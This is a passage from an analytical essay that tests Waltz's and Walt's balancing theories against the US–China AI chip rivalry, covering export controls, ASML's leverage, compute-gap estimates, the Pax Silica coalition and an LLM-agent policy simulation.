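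Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira (2024), in *China as a Threat and Balancing Behavior*, classify bans and export controls as external balancing. They use political scientist Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, in which states balance against the most threatening state, which need not be the strongest. For Walt, threat depends on a state's total power, proximity, offensive capabilities and perceived intentions, but Papageorgiou, Can and Vieira argue that distance matters little for emerging technologies. They rank three forms of external balancing by intensity. The last column of the table, which is not part of their scheme, gives the nearest equivalent in Waltz's terms.

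| Intensity | Form | Some of their examples | Nearest equivalent in Waltz's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Diplomatic and policy coordination | EU–US Trade and Technology Council; TSMC's plants in Arizona | Strengthening an alliance, though the plants also add to American capability |
| Moderate | Bans, restrictions and export controls | Bans on Huawei's 5G equipment; limits on chipmaking machines; the CHIPS Act | Denial, except for the CHIPS Act, which is internal balancing |
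| High | Strategic alignment that excludes the rival | Partnerships to develop technology together | Strengthening an alliance |

The ranking reflects how openly adversarial a policy is and how far it commits the partners, but it is a poor guide to how much the policy harms the rival. The October 2022 controls rank as only moderate, although they have probably deprived China of more compute than any partnership in the highest category. Pax Silica is hard to place because it excludes China, as strategic alignment does, but its members have made no firmer commitments than in ordinary diplomatic coordination.

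Papageorgiou and colleagues describe their study as a plausibility probe, a preliminary check on whether a theory deserves a full test. They combine indicators of China's capabilities, such as patents, publications and market shares, with policy decisions from 2017 to 2023. This evidence can show that Western governments adopted restrictions while China's capabilities were growing, but not that the threat caused the restrictions. The United States was pressing its allies to exclude Huawei in the same years, and an ally that gave in to this pressure would look the same in the data as one that feared China.

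Their interpretation of TSMC's Arizona plants has a similar weakness. They consider the second plant a political decision because they see no significant economic benefit in it for TSMC or Taiwan. TSMC has since brought forward production there because its American customers asked it to.

### The MATCH Act and chokepoint suppliers

The Netherlands is hard to reconcile with Waltz's view that the leader of a bipolar alliance could manage without any one junior ally. Its economy is small compared with America's, but neither the United States nor China can replace the Dutch company ASML.

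The dispute over the MATCH Act shows how much leverage this gives the Dutch. The bill, introduced in the US Congress in 2026, would press allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking equipment, including older immersion machines that ASML still sells to China. If allies did not do so by a deadline, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. In *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, Chen and Tozzi (2026) also argue that the United States must rally its partners to keep such equipment from China.

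Martindale (2026), in *US Secures Netherlands for Pax Silica Alliance*, reported that tension over the bill remained even as the Dutch joined the coalition in June. Joining required little of them because the declaration is not binding, but ASML would lose some of its largest customers if the Dutch matched the American restrictions.

Washington can put pressure on ASML because its EUV machines contain American parts, including light sources from San Diego. But cutting off those parts would also hurt Intel, Micron, and TSMC's Arizona plants, which need ASML's machines. Punishing ASML would therefore do the United States more harm than it risked in the 1956 Suez crisis, when it could threaten Britain's currency without losing anything it needed itself.

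The Dutch would also find it hard to change sides, because they rely on NATO for their defence and ASML could not easily replace its American suppliers. Waltz's claim that a leader can do without its junior allies therefore fails when those allies control chokepoints, but his claim that they have few alternatives still holds. This fits the record since 2019, in which the Dutch have gone along with every major round of controls but have delayed some and kept others narrower than Washington wanted. In 2024 they also obtained an exemption from the American equipment rule.

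### Effects on China

The best evidence that the controls slow China is its shortage of compute, visible in the limited capacity of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. This is a forecast, but it comes from a company with reason to reassure its investors.

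Critics reply that the controls have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Huang wants to sell more chips in China, but DeepSeek's move to Huawei's hardware supports his point.

China's pursuit of self-reliance began before the American export controls and does not depend only on American policy. In September 2025, when Nvidia could again sell some chips in China, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of those chips. Lifting the controls now would probably not restore China's earlier dependence on American chips.

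The effect also depends on what a coalition withholds. Denying China finished chips leaves its developers short of compute but gives Huawei customers. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. Selling the H200 to China while restricting equipment therefore takes customers from Huawei without helping it produce more, but it also gives Chinese developers more compute immediately.

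Even successful denial may work only once. If B's controls hold A's side at 70 units for three years, and A then reaches 80 with inputs of its own, B has gained three years but can no longer use the same controls. EUV lithography is the most important of these inputs for China. In *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025), Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

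## Does state behaviour fit the theory?

In *Theory of International Politics* (pp. 124–128), Waltz expects weaker powers to gain on stronger ones, because a balance that breaks down tends to return. He also expects rivals to imitate each other's successful practices, and secondary states to join the weaker side if they are free to choose. Waltz was writing about power as a whole, so applying these predictions to AI extends his argument. By the end of 2026 China had not clearly gained on the United States in AI, the two had copied some of each other's policies, and many states had joined the stronger side.

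### Has China narrowed the gap?

The United States started well ahead. It had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China had about 15 per cent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an Epoch AI study of more than 500 machines. The study relies on public data, so it may miss machines that Chinese owners do not disclose. The Carnegie Endowment puts the American share of advanced AI clusters in May 2025 at almost three-quarters.

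Individual data centres can be followed over time. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the power capacity of Huawei's campus from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were inside. They estimated that it held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, with the combined computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. This is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2. Their 90 per cent interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2.

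The table combines the building history in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) with Epoch AI's record of the world's largest AI data centre. The capacity of the largest centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and the last row assumes that this continues.

| Date | Horinger (H100 equivalents) | World's largest | Horinger's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 300,000 | 6% |
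| November 2026 | 81,000 | about 1.1 million | 7% |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | about 5 million | 3% |

Horinger's compute more than quadrupled between June 2025 and August 2026, but this only kept pace with the leader, so the absolute gap grew from about 280,000 H100 equivalents to more than a million. One campus does not represent a whole country, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed it. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, both at home and in rented data centres abroad.

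Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, predict that Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but probably not catch up, because export controls restrict its main ways of expanding.

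The United States and China are closer in model performance than in data centres. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, every leading model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index is more favourable to China. Business Today (2026) quotes its finding that the performance gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025. By March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 per cent. A lead that small can still take months to close, but the two sources disagree about which country has led.

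How closely Chinese models match American ones depends on the test. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A week later British and American government institutes published a cyber assessment, whose results matter more for a theory about security (NIST, 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

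Later estimates do not show a shrinking lag either. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. That is within the range Epoch AI had already measured, so the lag looks roughly constant. However, Waltz predicts that states will try to balance whether or not they achieve a balance (p. 128), and China's spending on chips fits that prediction well.

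### Similar tools, different strategies

American and Chinese policies have grown more alike since 2022. Both governments subsidise chip plants, own shares in chipmakers and control exports of AI technology. Each has also copied the other. The American stake in Intel resembles Chinese practice. In October 2025 China announced that some foreign goods containing small amounts of its rare earths would need a Chinese export licence, a rule much like the American one on foreign products. It suspended the rule a month later.

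Similar policies do not prove imitation, though. Two governments that fear losing access to chips may both subsidise factories without either learning from the other. The rare-earth rule is better evidence of imitation because it resembles a specific legal device the United States had already used against China.

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, compare how the United States, China and the European Union use subsidies, export controls and limits on foreign investment in the chip industry. They argue that the three approaches look alike but differ greatly. All three want more self-sufficiency, but their constitutions, legal institutions and relations with business make some tools easier to use than others. The American executive can tighten export controls quickly under existing law, whereas the CHIPS Act needed Congress. China's party-state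 can direct investment from the top. The EU shares power with its member states, so much of the work falls to national governments.

They therefore predict that the United States will continue to favour export controls over large-scale industrial policy and that China will keep relying on state-led investment. The prediction about China has held up. The American record since 2025 is mixed, because the government has taken a stake in Intel and allowed sales of H200 chips to China. Allowing those sales fits another of their arguments, that domestic commercial and political pressures slow escalation between rivals.

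Bradford and colleagues present their account as a supplement to explanations based on power and threat, and Waltz would probably have accepted it as one. He distinguishes a theory of international politics, which explains why states in similar positions behave similarly, from a theory of foreign policy, which explains why their responses differ (pp. 121–123). His theory can explain why both rivals want their own chips, but not why one uses a state fund and the other a tax credit.

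The political scientist John Mearsheimer finds this division unconvincing. In *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), he points out that the actions of great powers largely determine international outcomes. If Waltz's theory cannot predict those actions, it is hard to see how it can reliably predict the outcomes. AI gives the objection some force, because Washington's decision whether to sell H200s to China affects how much compute China has, and therefore how fast it can gain.

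### Why states join the stronger side

Waltz wrote that secondary states, if they can choose, "flock to the weaker side" because the stronger side threatens them (p. 127). In AI the United States is the stronger side, yet about two dozen countries have joined it in Pax Silica. Membership is weak evidence of alignment because the declaration isn't binding, but it is still the opposite of what Waltz predicted.

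Part of the answer is in his own text, where he writes that states join the weaker side only if their joining makes it strong enough to deter an attack. By analogy, a government needs an AI partner that can supply it. China offers good open-weight models, but it has too few advanced chips even for its own developers.

Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory gives a different explanation. Japan and India have territorial disputes with China, and Australia has faced a campaign of Chinese trade restrictions. If these states fear China more than they fear the United States, they are balancing when they join the United States, even though it is the stronger power. This explanation works less well for Chile, Costa Rica or Qatar, which have no comparable quarrel with Beijing. The argument also becomes circular if the only evidence that a state fears China is that it has joined the American coalition.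 A fair test needs a measure of threat from before the state joined, such as its defence plans or the history of its disputes.

Other members may be bandwagoning. Schweller argues in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that many states ally with the stronger side in the hope of gain. The Gulf states fit this description, since they want Nvidia's chips and American data centres, and so do countries with minerals to sell. Japan's membership is harder to label, because the same choice counts as bandwagoning if the measure is power and as balancing if the measure is threat.

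Some members may have had little choice about joining. The United States defends Japan and South Korea and licenses the chips that almost every member wants, so Waltz's condition that states be free to choose may not hold. But India and Kazakhstan, which have no American defence guarantee and so were freer to refuse, also joined.

Waltz could also object to treating AI separately. He insists that a state's capabilities "cannot be sectored and separately weighed" (p. 131), and ranks states by population, territory, resources, economy, military strength, and political stability and competence together. Using overall power helps his first prediction, because China has gained greatly in overall power since 1979 even if it still trails in AI. It helps less with his prediction about secondary states, because the United States is still stronger by most overall measures, so its partners have joined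 the stronger side whether power is measured overall or in AI alone.

### The August 2026 letter and states that deal with both sides

In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a rival to the American coalition. The next month Reuters obtained a draft letter from the US State Department to the 35 signatories of its June statement on AI. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's central warning: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." Countries that joined China's framework would lose their place in Pax Silica and the investment opportunities that come with it. An American official said it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while signing up to China's competing vision.

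Kazakhstan prompted the letter by joining Pax Silica in June and then China's framework. It is the only country known to be in both. It borders China and has minerals that chipmakers need, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with both sides. According to The Next Web, Reuters could not establish when or in what form Washington would send the letter.

The draft cannot explain why states joined, since they signed before it appeared, but it complicates any later test. A member that now stays out of China's organisation may prefer the American side or may only fear exclusion, and its membership alone cannot distinguish between the two motives.

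The United Arab Emirates deals with both the United States and China without belonging to both coalitions. It is a member of Pax Silica and buys Nvidia chips under American licences, but its telephone companies built their 5G networks partly with Huawei equipment, and it joined the BRICS group, which includes China, in 2024. Its main AI company, G42, sold its holdings in Chinese firms before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The Emiratis have thus given up Chinese ties where Washington controls something they need, and kept other Chinese ties.

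Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls countries in this position "technological swing states". They have enough technical capacity to matter and enough freedom to delay commitments, align on only some issues, or mediate between competing rules. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. All three have since signed the San Francisco Declaration on illicit technology transfers, so they may now have less room for ambiguity.

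Some states also show signs of the fear that Waltz described. India has asked Washington for assurances against a sudden cutoff, and CNAS (2025), an American think tank, reported growing interest among US allies in compute from outside the United States. A state can join the stronger side to get its chips and still try to depend on it less. Waltz's remarks on self-help allow for this, although his account of a choice between two sides does not.

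### A simulation with AI agents

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can simulate how companies, agencies and governments respond to policy. The researchers built AI agents from public records such as votes, filings and lobbying disclosures, gave each agent private evidence, and let the agents propose joint action to named partners. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese agents.

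This result is little evidence of how states behave, even though it fits the idea of two opposed camps. The models behind the agents learned from text that already describes the rivalry, and the researchers built each agent from its counterpart's past behaviour. An agent playing an American ministry would therefore be expected to avoid a Chinese partner. Le and colleagues hid later events from the agents, but concede that this does not erase what a model learned in training. They also cite research showing that role-playing models agree with one another more than real people do, so the 77 coalitions are far from 77 independent observations.

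Dividing the work among agents did not improve the forecasts either. A model fine-tuned on the same records predicted at least as well whom a policy would help or harm. The real Kazakhstan also did something that none of the simulated coalitions did.

### What would count against the predictions?

Waltz admits that his predictions are indeterminate. He expects only a loose and changeable balance, so hardly any distribution of power can refute him. He also warns that it is too easy to blame domestic politics whenever states fail to balance (pp. 124–125). In 2000 he wrote that realists can predict that a disrupted balance will one day return, but not when, so China could trail for another thirty years without contradicting him.

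Critics see this as a serious defect. The political scientist John Vasquez argued in 1997 that realists had protected the balancing proposition by revising it each time the evidence went against it. The replies about Pax Silica carry the same risk. If joining China counts as balancing against power, joining the United States counts as balancing against threat, and every other state is said not to be free to choose, no choice could count against the theory.

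Fixing the tests in advance would reduce that risk. Waltz set no thresholds, and those in the table are only one possible set.

| Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Weaker powers gain on stronger ones | China keeps investing heavily until 2035, but its share of world compute and its lag in models are no better than in 2025 |
| Rivals imitate each other | A method works for one rival for ten years, and the other can afford it but does not adopt it |
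| Secondary states join the weaker side | States that can buy comparable chips from either side, and need neither for their defence, mostly join the stronger |

Hardly any state meets the conditions in the last row, because China cannot yet export comparable chips in quantity. The growth of Pax Silica is therefore a poor test of Waltz's claim about states that are free to choose. A better test will be possible if Huawei can supply foreign customers on a large scale.

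Waltz advised looking for difficult cases, in which states do what the theory expects despite strong reasons not to (p. 125). His example was the 1894 alliance between republican France and autocratic Russia. China reportedly refused an Nvidia chip in September 2025 even though its developers were short of compute, which is a comparable case of internal balancing. For secondary states, the equivalent would be a country giving up American chips to join China's side. Kazakhstan has joined China's side, but it has joined the American side too.
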